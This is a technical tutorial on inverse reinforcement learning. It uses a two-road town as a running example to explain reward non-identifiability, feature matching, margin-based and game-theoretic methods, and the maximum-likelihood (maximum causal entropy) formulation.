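# Inferring Rewards from Demonstrations: Maximum-Likelihood and Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning

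## Recovering a reward from behaviour: the problem and its terms

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring what an agent is trying to achieve from a record of what it does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer specifies a reward, a numerical score for each situation or action, and an algorithm searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. In IRL, we instead observe an *expert*, an agent that already does the task well, and look for a reward that would explain its behaviour.

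Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem for control systems in 1964, under the name inverse optimal control. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) brought the problem into machine learning. Economists separately came to a similar problem by estimating people's preferences from sequences of choices, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces how economics and machine learning arrived at similar mathematics.

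Inferring rewards is useful in practice because good rewards are hard to write by hand. Driving is the standard example. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a designer would have to specify exactly how to trade off everything a driver cares about. Although most people can drive, hardly anyone could say how much time an awkward turn would have to save to be worth making.

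### From reward to behaviour

The usual model of the agent's world is a *Markov decision process* (MDP). For a driver crossing a town, the *state* $s$ could be the stretch of road the car is on, and the *action* $a$ the turn the driver takes at the end of it. The *transition probabilities* $p(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of each next state. They depend only on the current state and action, not on how the car got there, which is the Markov property. The *reward* $r(s,a)$ scores each state-action pair, for instance as minus the number of minutes it takes. Some papers use cost, which is reward with the sign reversed. A *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less, so a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$.

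A *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. When the driver follows a policy from a starting state, the result is a *trajectory* $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots)$, and its probability is a product of the driver's choices and the world's responses:

$$p(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_{t} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

The *return* of a trajectory is its discounted sum of rewards, $\sum_t \gamma^t r(s_t, a_t)$. A policy's expected return $J(\pi, r)$ is the average return over the trajectories it produces, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

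The forward problem is to find an optimal policy given the whole MDP. In the inverse problem, the reward is missing. We are given the rest of the MDP, or at least a way to sample from it, and a set of *demonstrations*, which are recorded trajectories of the expert. The task is to find a reward that explains the expert's behaviour.

### Return as occupancy times reward

Much of what follows is easier to state with one more quantity. The *occupancy measure* $d_\pi(s,a)$ is how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits discounted:

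$$d_\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \mathbb{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\Big].$$

Here $\mathbb{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The return adds up rewards step by step. If we group the same terms by state-action pair instead, the expected return becomes

$$J(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

We can check this with a town that has two kinds of road. The driver starts on a congested main road, where each block takes four minutes. Each block on the back streets takes one minute. At the end of each block, the driver can stay on the same kind of road or switch, which adds a minute. Let $\gamma = 1/2$, which is unrealistically low but keeps the arithmetic short.

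The expert turns off the main road at once and stays on the back streets. This gives one visit to (main road, switch) with weight 1, then visits to (back streets, stay) whose weights sum to $1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + \dots = 1$.

Suppose a *learner*, the policy being trained to behave like the expert, currently stays on the main road or switches to the back streets with equal probability, and always returns from the back streets to the main road. Let $x$ and $y$ be its discounted visits to the main road and the back streets. The start contributes 1 to $x$. Half of the main-road visits and all of the back-street visits lead to the main road one step later, at half the weight. So $x = 1 + \tfrac12(\tfrac12 x + y)$ and $y = \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 x$, which gives $x = 1.6$ and $y = 0.4$.

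| State and action | Reward (minus minutes) | Expert's occupancy | Learner's occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road, stay | −4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Main road, switch | −5 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Back streets, stay | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Back streets, switch | −2 | 0 | 0.4 |

Multiplying down the columns gives an expected return of $-5 - 1 = -6$ for the expert and $-3.2 - 4 - 0.8 = -8$ for the learner.

Each occupancy column sums to 2, which is $1/(1-\gamma)$. Some papers, such as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025), multiply the occupancies by $1-\gamma$ so that they sum to 1 and form a probability distribution. This rescales every return by the same factor, so it doesn't change how policies compare.

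In this formula, the policy and the environment affect the return only through the occupancy measure. A learner whose occupancy measure matches the expert's therefore gets the same return as the expert under *every* reward, including the true one, which is unknown in IRL.

### Why want the reward at all

If the aim is only to copy the expert, *behavioural cloning* is more direct. It fits a policy to the expert's state-action pairs by supervised learning, typically by maximising the log-probability of the demonstrated actions, and uses neither a reward nor the environment. A policy with low error on the demonstrations can still fail when it runs, as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, because its small mistakes can take it to states that the demonstrations never covered.

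Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, illustrate the difference between copying actions and inferring a reward with a robot that has to drive across a city quickly. A cloned policy might learn to turn right at a particular intersection, but it has no basis for choosing an action at an intersection the expert never visited. A robot that has instead learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs can plan a route through streets that aren't in the data.

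A reward can also be much more compact than a policy. Ng and Russell called it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*). In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, the largest published application of IRL, Barnes and colleagues (2023) learned a reward for road segments from about 110 million recorded trips, on a road network with 200 million states. The same table of rewards serves every destination, whereas the best turn at a junction depends on where the driver is going. For a town of 1,000 road segments with three possible turns each, a table of rewards has 3,000 entries, while a table of policies covering every destination has 3 million.

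Routes predicted from the learned reward matched the driver's entire route on about 50% of trips. A baseline that chose the fastest route, with hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns, did so on 43%.

People can also inspect a reward. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a popular road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. A model by Barnes and colleagues gave every road segment its own adjustable reward. It learned a large positive value for the gated segment because drivers kept using it, and this odd value revealed the error in the map data. A table of turning probabilities for each destination would have contained the same evidence, but spread over many entries.

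The strongest reason to recover a reward is that it can be reused when the environment changes. Even a slight change can alter which policy is best, while the preferences behind the policy may stay the same. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives this as the reason rewards transfer better than policies. Rawat and Rust offer an example from economics. Denmark's taxes on new cars have long been very high and have varied little, so past behaviour contains almost no direct evidence of what Danes would do under a lower tax. Gillingham and colleagues estimated car owners' preferences under the existing tax and then solved for behaviour under other rates. In their simulations, a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher fuel tax left most citizens better off, raised more revenue and cut emissions. Those predictions are only as good as the estimated preferences,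 which are difficult for IRL to recover.

### Why the problem has no unique answer

If the reward is zero everywhere, each product of occupancy and reward is zero, so every policy has an expected return of zero and is optimal. In the two-road town, the optimal policies then include the expert's, the learner's, and driving back and forth between the two roads forever. If the only requirement is that the expert be optimal, the zero reward is a valid answer for any expert in any environment, but it doesn't distinguish the expert's policy from any other.

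Excluding the zero reward by hand still leaves many rewards that fit the same behaviour. Doubling a reward doesn't change the optimal policy, and neither does potential shaping, which adds a term built from a function's values at the current and next states. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore treat such differences as ignorable. They are more concerned about differences that do change the optimal policy, but perhaps only in states the demonstrations never reached.

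Suppose the two-road town has a traffic light on every main-road block and none on the back streets. A driver who minimises minutes turns off the main road and stays off, and so does a driver who cares only about avoiding traffic lights. Their trajectories are identical, so observing more ordinary mornings won't distinguish them. Then roadworks slow the back streets to five minutes a block. The first driver should now stay on the main road, for a return of −8 rather than the −10 from turning off and staying off, while the second should turn off as before. Someone who inferred the wrong reward would have matched the demonstrations perfectly but would now predict the wrong route.

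More data of the same kind cannot remove this ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli stress that it remains even if the expert's policy is known exactly, and that the rewards consistent with that policy can lead to different policies in a new environment. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* had already identified this degeneracy as a key issue, and *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) argues that a sensible definition of the problem should have a set of feasible rewards as its solution, not a single reward.

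How much the ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Abbeel and Ng wanted a policy that performs about as well as the expert's, and their method can find one without recovering the expert's reward. But picking the wrong reward is a failure for someone who wants to learn the expert's preferences or plan in a changed environment.

### Three choices that define a method

To recover a usable reward, a method must supplement the demonstrations with three choices: the class of rewards to search, the model of how the expert acts, and the measure of how well a reward's predicted behaviour matches the data.

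The *reward class* might contain all weighted sums of a few features, such as minutes, distance and number of turns. It might instead contain every function a certain neural network can represent, or allow a separate number for each road segment. Barnes and colleagues tried all three, with about 3,900, 144,000 and 360 million parameters respectively. A small class excludes many rival explanations, but it may also exclude the true one. It doesn't necessarily exclude the zero reward, since setting every weight in a weighted sum to zero produces it.

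The model of the expert links reward to behaviour, and Lazzati and Metelli regard an IRL problem as incomplete without one. A single wrong turn rules out an otherwise fitting reward if the expert is assumed to be exactly optimal, but only makes that reward less likely if the expert is assumed to be noisily optimal, choosing better actions more often. The choice of model also affects the degeneracy above. Under the zero reward, no action is better than another, so a noisily optimal driver in the two-road town would stay or switch with equal probability. An expert who turns off the main road every morning is therefore strong evidence against that reward. Other ambiguities remain under either model.

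The third choice is how to measure the match with the expert's behaviour. A method can look for the reward under which the expert outperforms alternative policies by the widest margin, or the one that makes the recorded actions most probable. It can also train a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and turn the classifier's output into a reward. IRL methods differ mainly in these three choices, and each can be changed while keeping the other two.

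Most IRL algorithms follow the same pattern. The algorithm starts with some reward, finds a policy that does well under it, compares that policy's behaviour with the demonstrations, adjusts the reward and repeats. With a few exceptions, IRL algorithms therefore have to solve a forward reinforcement learning problem each time they update the reward. Even with a good deal of engineering to reduce this computation, Barnes and colleagues needed 1.4 GPU-years to train their final model.

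## Classic inverse reinforcement learning: constraints, margins and matched features

Stuart Russell posed the machine-learning version of the problem in 1998. According to an entry on the forum LessWrong, his reasons included that the rewards of humans and animals aren't directly visible but might be inferred from their behavior. A machine learning a task from a demonstrator could also infer the demonstrator's reward as an intermediate step. Two years later, *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* presented three algorithms. Two need the expert's whole policy, and the third needs only recorded trajectories.

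### The rewards that make a policy optimal

A reward explains an optimal expert if no other policy has a higher return under it. Comparing the expert with every alternative is impractical even in small problems, since 25 states with four actions each allow $4^{25}$, or about $10^{15}$, deterministic policies. But a policy is optimal exactly when taking a different action once, in any state, and then returning to the policy never increases the return, so only $25 \times 3 = 75$ conditions need checking. In the robotics lectures *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives these conditions as follows.

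Let $R(s)$ be a reward that depends only on the state, and let $V^\pi(s)$ be the expert's expected return starting from $s$. The expert earns $R(s)$ whichever action it takes next, so only the value of the next state matters. For every state $s$ and alternative action $a$, the expert's action $\pi(s)$ must satisfy

$$\sum_{s'} \big[p(s' \mid s, \pi(s)) - p(s' \mid s, a)\big]\, V^\pi(s') \ge 0.$$

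The value is itself a linear function of the reward, $V^\pi = (I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R$, where $P_\pi$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy. Substituting it gives a set of linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, with $P_a$ the transition matrix for always taking action $a$:

$$(P_\pi - P_a)(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

In the two-road town, suppose switching takes no extra time, so each road has a single reward, $R_M$ for the main road and $R_B$ for the back streets. With $\gamma = 1/2$, a driver who turns onto the back streets and stays there has $V(B) = 2R_B$ and $V(M) = R_M + R_B$. Heading for the back streets is optimal when $V(B) \ge V(M)$, so all the inequalities reduce to $R_B \ge R_M$. The zero reward satisfies this, as does any reward that favours the back streets.

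To pick one reward, Ng and Russell look for the one that most clearly separates the expert's policy from the others. Write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the return from taking action $a$ once and then following the expert. Their linear program maximises

$$\sum_s \Big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s)) - \max_{a \ne \pi(s)} Q^\pi(s,a)\Big] - \lambda \sum_s |R(s)|,$$

subject to the inequalities above and a bound $|R(s)| \le R_{\max}$. The bound stops the margin from growing forever, and the penalty $\lambda$ favours rewards that are zero in most states.

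In the town, the margin is $\tfrac12(R_B - R_M)$ in each state, or $R_B - R_M$ in total. With $R_{\max} = 1$, any $\lambda$ below 1 gives $R_B = 1$ and $R_M = -1$, while any $\lambda$ above 1 gives the zero reward again. The program correctly ranks the back streets higher, but the bound $R_{\max}$ sets the size of the difference. The difference would be the same whether a main-road block took two minutes or forty, so the result is a poor guide to what the driver would do during roadworks.

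Ng and Russell call these selection rules heuristics. They tested the algorithms on small problems, including a five-by-five grid and the mountain car, in which an underpowered car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. They concluded that IRL was feasible at least for moderately sized problems. The tests were favourable because the expert was optimal for a reward that the experimenters had chosen.

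### Matching features instead of finding the reward

Trajectories don't show what the expert would do in states it never visited, so they don't supply all the one-step inequalities. Ng and Russell's third algorithm therefore compares the expert's estimated return with the returns of a growing list of other policies. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses a similar comparison, but only to find a policy that does about as well as the expert.

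The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$. A policy's *feature expectations* are its expected discounted feature totals:

$$\mu(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \phi(s_t, a_t)\Big] = \sum_{s,a} d_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a).$$

The return is then $w \cdot \mu(\pi)$, and the gap in return between expert and learner is $w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi))$, where $\mu_E$ is the expert's feature expectations. If the learner's feature expectations match the expert's, the gap is zero for every $w$. Matching feature expectations is easier than matching the whole occupancy measure, since there are only $k$ of them.

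If they don't match, the worst case depends on how large the weights can be. For weights of length at most 1, the product $w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi))$ is largest when $w$ has length 1 and points in the same direction as the difference. Its value is then the length of the difference:

$$\max_{\|w\|_2 \le 1} \big|w \cdot (\mu_E - \mu(\pi))\big| = \|\mu_E - \mu(\pi)\|_2.$$

A learner within distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's feature expectations therefore loses at most $\epsilon$ in return, whatever the true weights are.

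A less consistent driver in the two-road town turns off at once on half of all mornings and stays on the main road on the other half. The features count main-road blocks and switches. Turning off gives feature expectations of $(1, 1)$ and staying gives $(2, 0)$, so this expert averages $(1.5, 0.5)$. The wandering learner from the earlier table has $(1.6, 1.2)$. Subtracting the learner's expectations from the expert's gives $(-0.1, -0.7)$, which has length 0.71. A reward that penalises only main-road blocks, with weights $(-1, 0)$, gives a gap of only 0.1 between the two, whereas weights of $(-0.14, -0.99)$ give the full 0.71.

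Abbeel and Ng's algorithm repeatedly looks for this worst case:

1. Start with any policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the largest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most $\epsilon$.
4. Otherwise, solve the full reinforcement learning problem for those weights, add the resulting policy to the list and go back to step 2.

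Geometrically, step 2 finds the direction that best separates the expert's point from the learner's points, which is the calculation a support vector machine performs. The margin equals the distance from the expert to the nearest mixture of the policies found so far. For the inconsistent driver, the loop runs as follows.

| Round | Weights (main road, switch) | Policy added | Its feature expectations | Remaining distance |
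|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | Wandering learner | (1.6, 1.2) | 0.71 |
| 1 | (−0.14, −0.99) | Stay on the main road | (2, 0) | 0.32 |
| 2 | (−0.95, −0.32) | Turn off and stay off | (1, 1) | 0 |

Tossing a coin each morning between the last two policies matches the expert exactly. But under the final weights, turning off returns about −1.3 and staying on the main road returns about −1.9, so someone maximising that reward would always turn off. The guarantee applies to the mixture of policies and does not ensure that the weights are right.

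The number of rounds needed grows roughly in proportion to $k \log k$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. The same is true of the number of demonstrations: to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's return with probability $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\epsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\log\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

For the town, with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the worst-case bound is about 7,000 trajectories, but the experiments needed far fewer. On a 128-by-128 grid divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region, a few trajectories brought the learner close to the expert's return. Copying the expert's action in states it had visited and acting randomly elsewhere needed far more to do as well. Here too the expert was optimal and its reward was exactly a weighted sum of the given features. If the true reward is only approximately such a sum, the learner's shortfall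 grows in proportion to the approximation error.

Abbeel and Ng also taught a simulated car five driving styles, each from two minutes of one author's driving. The learned weight on collisions was −0.077 for a "nice" driver and +0.234 for a "nasty" one who tried to hit other cars. Other weights were less informative. The nice driver was meant to prefer the middle lane to the left lane, but the two lanes received almost identical weights, 0.0078 and 0.0077. The learned policies resembled the demonstrated styles, but there was no true reward to score them against. The experimenters also picked each policy by inspection from the results of 30 rounds.

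### Maximum margin planning

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted a reward that a robot's route planner could use on new maps. Their training data can therefore include many maps, each with its own start, goal and demonstrated path. They also changed the margin. A path that differs from the demonstration in one place should score only slightly worse, while a completely different path should score much worse. For each demonstration $i$, with feature totals $\mu_i$, the method asks for weights such that

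$$w \cdot \mu_i + \zeta_i \ge \max_\pi \big[w \cdot \mu(\pi) + L_i(\pi)\big].$$

The loss $L_i(\pi)$ measures how far a policy departs from the demonstration, for instance by counting the places it visits that the demonstrator didn't. The slack $\zeta_i$ allows violations, and the method minimises a penalty on these violations plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The zero reward now violates the constraint wherever some policy has a positive loss.

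At each training step, the planner finds the best path under the current reward plus a bonus for departing from the demonstration. The weights then shift towards the features of the demonstrated path and away from those of the planner's path. The bonus makes wrong paths more attractive during training, so if the planner still follows the demonstration, that path should win by a clear margin once the bonus is removed. Each update needs only one run of a fast planner per map, so the method can handle maps too large for a general-purpose optimiser.

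The method learned from one example path on a satellite image to follow roads in a different part of the map, and from another to hide among trees. Ratliff and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the demonstrator's next move. It was right 70–85% of the time, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. If errors were independent, even a classifier with 85% accuracy would get 20 moves in a row right only about 4% of the time. A later version of the method, described in *Learning to search* (Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, 2009), guided vehicles over hundreds of kilometres of natural terrain.

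### Playing a game against the reward

A learner that matches the expert's features does almost as well as the expert, but also almost as badly. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove this ceiling by assuming that the designer knows the sign of each feature, that is, whether more of it is good or bad. With every feature written so that more is better, the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. The learner then solves

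$$\max_\pi \min_w\; w \cdot (\mu(\pi) - \mu_E).$$

This is a zero-sum game. One player chooses the reward weights that minimize the learner's advantage over the expert, and the other chooses the policy that maximizes it. The learner can always get an advantage of zero by copying the expert, so the value of the game is never negative. If the value is positive, the learner beats the expert under every reward in the class.

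Suppose the expert is the wandering driver, with 1.6 main-road blocks and 1.2 switches, and both features are known to be bad. Feature matching would reproduce the wandering. The game's solution turns off on 80% of mornings and stays on the main road on the rest, giving $(1.2, 0.8)$. Both values are 0.4 lower than the expert's, so the solution is at least 0.4 better under any allowed weights.

The game-theoretic algorithm solves a reinforcement learning problem in each round, then raises the weight of features on which the new policy does worse than the expert and lowers the others. The number of rounds grows with $\log k$ instead of $k \log k$. In a driving simulator, a deliberately bad expert drove slowly and had 2.23 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method copied this behavior exactly, while the game-theoretic algorithm drove at medium speed with no collisions. But it produced the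 same speed and collision rate without an expert, which suggests that the improvement came from knowing the signs of the features and not from the demonstration. If the designer is unsure of the signs and includes each feature together with its negative, the value of the game falls to zero and the algorithm mimics the expert.

*Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming* (Syed, Bowling and Schapire, 2008) solves the same game without a loop. In a valid occupancy measure, visits to a state must equal its starting probability plus discounted arrivals from other states. These constraints are linear, so a single linear program can search all valid occupancy measures for the one with the largest worst-case advantage over the expert. Dividing the occupancy of each action by the total for its state then gives an ordinary policy. The same conversion turns a mixture of policies into an ordinary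 policy. For example, the driver who tosses a coin each morning has the same occupancy measure as one who turns off the main road with probability one third at the end of every block.

On a 48-by-48 grid with 2,304 features, the linear program took 11 seconds to reach 95% of the expert's return, while each version of the iterative algorithm took more than 1,100 seconds. The linear program did less well than the iterative algorithm when the expert was poor. With randomly drawn reward weights in a driving simulator, one expert averaged a return of 8.25, the linear program 8.84 and the iterative algorithm 9.83. Syed and colleagues suggest that the program chooses poorly among policies when several beat the expert. It also outputs only a policy, not an estimate of the expert's reward.

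### Inconsistent experts and unbroken ties

These methods have trouble inferring a reward from the driver who turns off only on some mornings. Ng and Russell's constraints require both actions to be optimal, so $R_B \ge R_M$ and $R_M \ge R_B$. Both roads must then have the same reward, which makes every policy optimal. Even with slack variables, maximum margin planning returns the zero reward if turning off and staying are the only two routes, because the two demonstrations push the weights in opposite directions. Abbeel and Ng's method can reproduce the behaviour, but only by mixing policies that are optimal for different rewards.

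Such inconsistency is normal. Rawat and Rust point out that an optimal policy generally has a single best action in each state, whereas the policies researchers estimate from real behaviour are mostly mixed.

Even when an expert is perfectly consistent, several rewards can explain their behaviour equally well, and different behaviour can also match the same features. If main-road blocks were the only feature, the driver who tosses a coin each morning would score 1.5, and so would one who leaves the main road two-thirds of the time and always comes straight back. Feature matching gives no reason to prefer one to the other. The maximum-entropy approach that Gleave and Toyer describe chooses, among the policies that match the features, the one whose actions are most random.

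## Finding the most likely reward when the expert is noisily optimal

If the expert is noisily optimal, every recorded action has a nonzero probability under every reward, even when the expert is inconsistent, like a driver who turns off the main road on only half of all mornings. We can then use maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a statistical model, to find the reward that makes the whole record most probable. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer called one version, maximum causal entropy IRL, the most popular formulation of IRL.

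### The soft-optimal expert

Take a single choice among actions with values $x_a$. An ordinary maximiser takes the action with the largest value. A *soft-optimal* agent chooses probabilities $q_a$ that maximise the expected value plus the entropy of the choice, $H(q) = -\sum_a q_a \log q_a$. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and reaches its maximum, the log of the number of actions, when all are equally likely. The solution, which Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, derives in a few lines, is

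$$\max_q \Big\{\sum_a q_a x_a + H(q)\Big\} = \log \sum_a e^{x_a}, \qquad q_a = \frac{e^{x_a}}{\sum_b e^{x_b}}.$$

The right side of the first equation, the *log-sum-exp*, is a softened maximum. It lies between the best value and the best value plus the log of the number of actions.

In a sequence of choices, the value of an action includes what follows it. Let $Q(s,a)$ be the value of taking action $a$ and then continuing soft-optimally, and let $V(s)$ be the log-sum-exp of the $Q$ values in state $s$:

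$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s'), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a \exp Q(s,a),$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big).$$

*Soft value iteration* solves these equations by starting with any guess for $Q$, computing $V$ from it, using $V$ to compute a new $Q$, and repeating. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to a unique solution. If the task has a fixed number of steps, one pass from the last step back to the first is enough. Replacing the log-sum-exp with a plain maximum gives ordinary value iteration, the standard method for finding an optimal policy.

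If we multiply every reward by ten, the soft-optimal policy nearly always takes the best action, and if we divide by ten, it acts almost at random. The expert's consistency therefore determines the size of the inferred reward, whereas Ng and Russell's linear program set it with an arbitrary bound. Some papers divide $Q$ by a temperature $\sigma$, but we can't tell a high temperature from small rewards using the demonstrations.

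### The likelihood and its gradient

Let $\theta$ be the adjustable parameters of the reward $r_\theta$, and $\pi_\theta$ the soft-optimal policy for that reward. The transition probabilities don't depend on $\theta$, so only the expert's choices matter for the fit. Averaged over the expert's trajectories, and with the usual discounting, the log-likelihood is

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(Q_\theta(s_t,a_t) - V_\theta(s_t)\big)\Big].$$

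Gleave and Toyer simplify this by writing each $Q$ as a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The value of every state after the first then appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and these terms cancel:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big].$$

The first term is the expert's return, and the second is the value a soft-optimal agent could obtain from the same starting state. Adding a constant to every reward raises both terms equally, so it doesn't improve the fit. The cancellation is exact when the transitions in the data occur with their true probabilities, and approximate for a finite set of demonstrations.

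To improve $\theta$ we need the gradient of $L$. The derivative of a log-sum-exp is an average weighted by the action probabilities, which gives

$$\nabla V_\theta(s) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\Big[\nabla r_\theta(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\nabla V_\theta(s')\Big].$$

Substituting this equation into itself step after step adds up the reward gradients along the soft-optimal policy's own trajectories. The gradient of the log-likelihood is therefore

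$$\nabla L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \nabla r_\theta(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

If the reward has a separate parameter for each state-action pair, the gradient for each parameter is the expert's occupancy of that pair minus the current soft-optimal policy's. A step along the gradient raises the reward for pairs the expert visits more often than the policy does and lowers it for pairs the expert visits less often. The updates stop when the two occupancy measures match.

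### Turning frequencies into rewards

An expert chooses between routes A and B ten times and picks A eight times. We can set $r(B) = 0$, since only the difference between the two rewards affects the choice. The probability of A is then $e^{r(A)}/(e^{r(A)} + 1)$. At $r(A) = 0$, the model gives A a probability of 0.5, while the expert picks it 80% of the time, so the gradient per trip is $0.8 - 0.5 = 0.3$. Raising $r(A)$ by 0.3 increases the model's probability of A to 57% and shrinks the gradient to 0.23. The gradient reaches zero when the probability is 0.8, which requires $e^{r(A)} = 4$. The most likely reward is therefore $\ln 4$, or about 1.39.

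If the expert had picked A all ten times, the likelihood would keep rising as $r(A)$ grew, and no finite reward would be the most likely. A prior over rewards, or a limit on their size, keeps the estimate finite.

Now suppose that the expert can either stop, for a reward of 0, or go on to a second state. Going on earns nothing in itself, but the second state offers two actions worth $r$ each. There is no discount. The value of the second state is $\ln(e^r + e^r) = r + \ln 2$, so the probability of going on is

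$$\frac{2e^r}{2e^r + 1}.$$

If the expert goes on 80% of the time, then $2e^r = 4$ and $r = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. This is half the reward inferred for route A from the same 80% frequency, because each action available in the second state adds to the probability of going on. With four actions there, the inferred reward would be zero, and with eight it would be −0.69, as if the expert disliked every action in that state.

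The inferred reward therefore depends on how the analyst divides up the available actions. If the two actions are two lanes of the same road, counting them as one action instead of two would double the inferred reward from 0.69 to 1.39.

*On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) uses an alternative model that avoids counting options in this way. Each action's probability is proportional to the exponential of its ordinary optimal value, which is calculated as if the expert will choose perfectly from then on, even though the current choice is noisy. In the stop-or-go example, the value of going on is then $r$, and the inferred reward is $\ln 4$ however many equal options follow. Ratia and colleagues found that this likelihood method gave better results on a grid world and a sailing simulator than the two other IRL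 methods they tested, one of which was Syed and Schapire's game-theoretic algorithm.

In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) illustrate a weakness of noisy choice on ordinary values with three equally good routes between two places. Two of the routes share their first stretch of road. Because of where the roads fork, this model gives the separate route a probability of 50% and each of the other two 25%. On the return trip the forks come in a different order, so the probabilities change. The soft-optimal model gives each route one third. It is therefore the better choice when the routes are real alternatives, but it misleads when an analyst has counted the same alternative twice.

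### The same estimate from matched features

For linear rewards, choosing the most random policy that matches the expert's features leads to the same estimate. Written out, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mu(\pi) = \mu_E, \qquad H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[-\sum_t \gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

$H(\pi)$ is the *causal entropy*, the randomness of the agent's choices given what it knows when it makes them. The argument for maximising it is that any less random policy would contain regularities that matching the features doesn't require. Gleave and Toyer also give a justification from game theory: if an adversary can pick the true distribution from those consistent with the data, predicting with the maximum-entropy distribution minimises the expected log loss.

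No reward appears in this problem, but solving it produces one. The standard method for a constrained problem is to attach a price $\theta_k$ to the mismatch in each feature:

$$\Lambda(\pi, \theta) = H(\pi) + \theta \cdot \big(\mu(\pi) - \mu_E\big).$$

For fixed prices, $\theta \cdot \mu_E$ is a constant. What remains, $H(\pi) + \theta \cdot \mu(\pi)$, is the entropy plus the expected return under the reward $\theta \cdot \phi(s,a)$. The policy that maximises it is therefore the soft-optimal policy for that reward, and the maximum is $\mathbb{E}[V_\theta(s_0)]$. The remaining task, called the dual problem, is to choose the prices that minimise

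$$g(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_\theta(s_0)\big] - \theta \cdot \mu_E.$$

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the expert's return is $\theta \cdot \mu_E$, so $g(\theta) = -L(\theta)$. The Lagrange multipliers that minimise $g$ therefore maximise $L$, which makes them the most likely reward weights.

*Maximum-Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Finite-Time Guarantees* (Zeng, Garcia and colleagues, 2022) proved this duality for tasks with no fixed end. The duality implies that the best average log-likelihood is minus the maximum entropy. This holds for the choice between routes A and B, where probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 give an entropy of 0.50 and the average log-likelihood of the ten trips is −0.50. The paper also notes that the likelihood is concave for linear rewards, so a search that keeps increasing the likelihood can't get stuck at a solution that is only locally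 best.

The agreement depends on the reward being linear in the features. If the reward is a neural network, the likelihood and its gradient are still well defined, but the expert's return no longer depends only on a fixed list of feature totals. Gleave and Toyer report that the method seems to work well in practice even though the entropy argument no longer justifies it.

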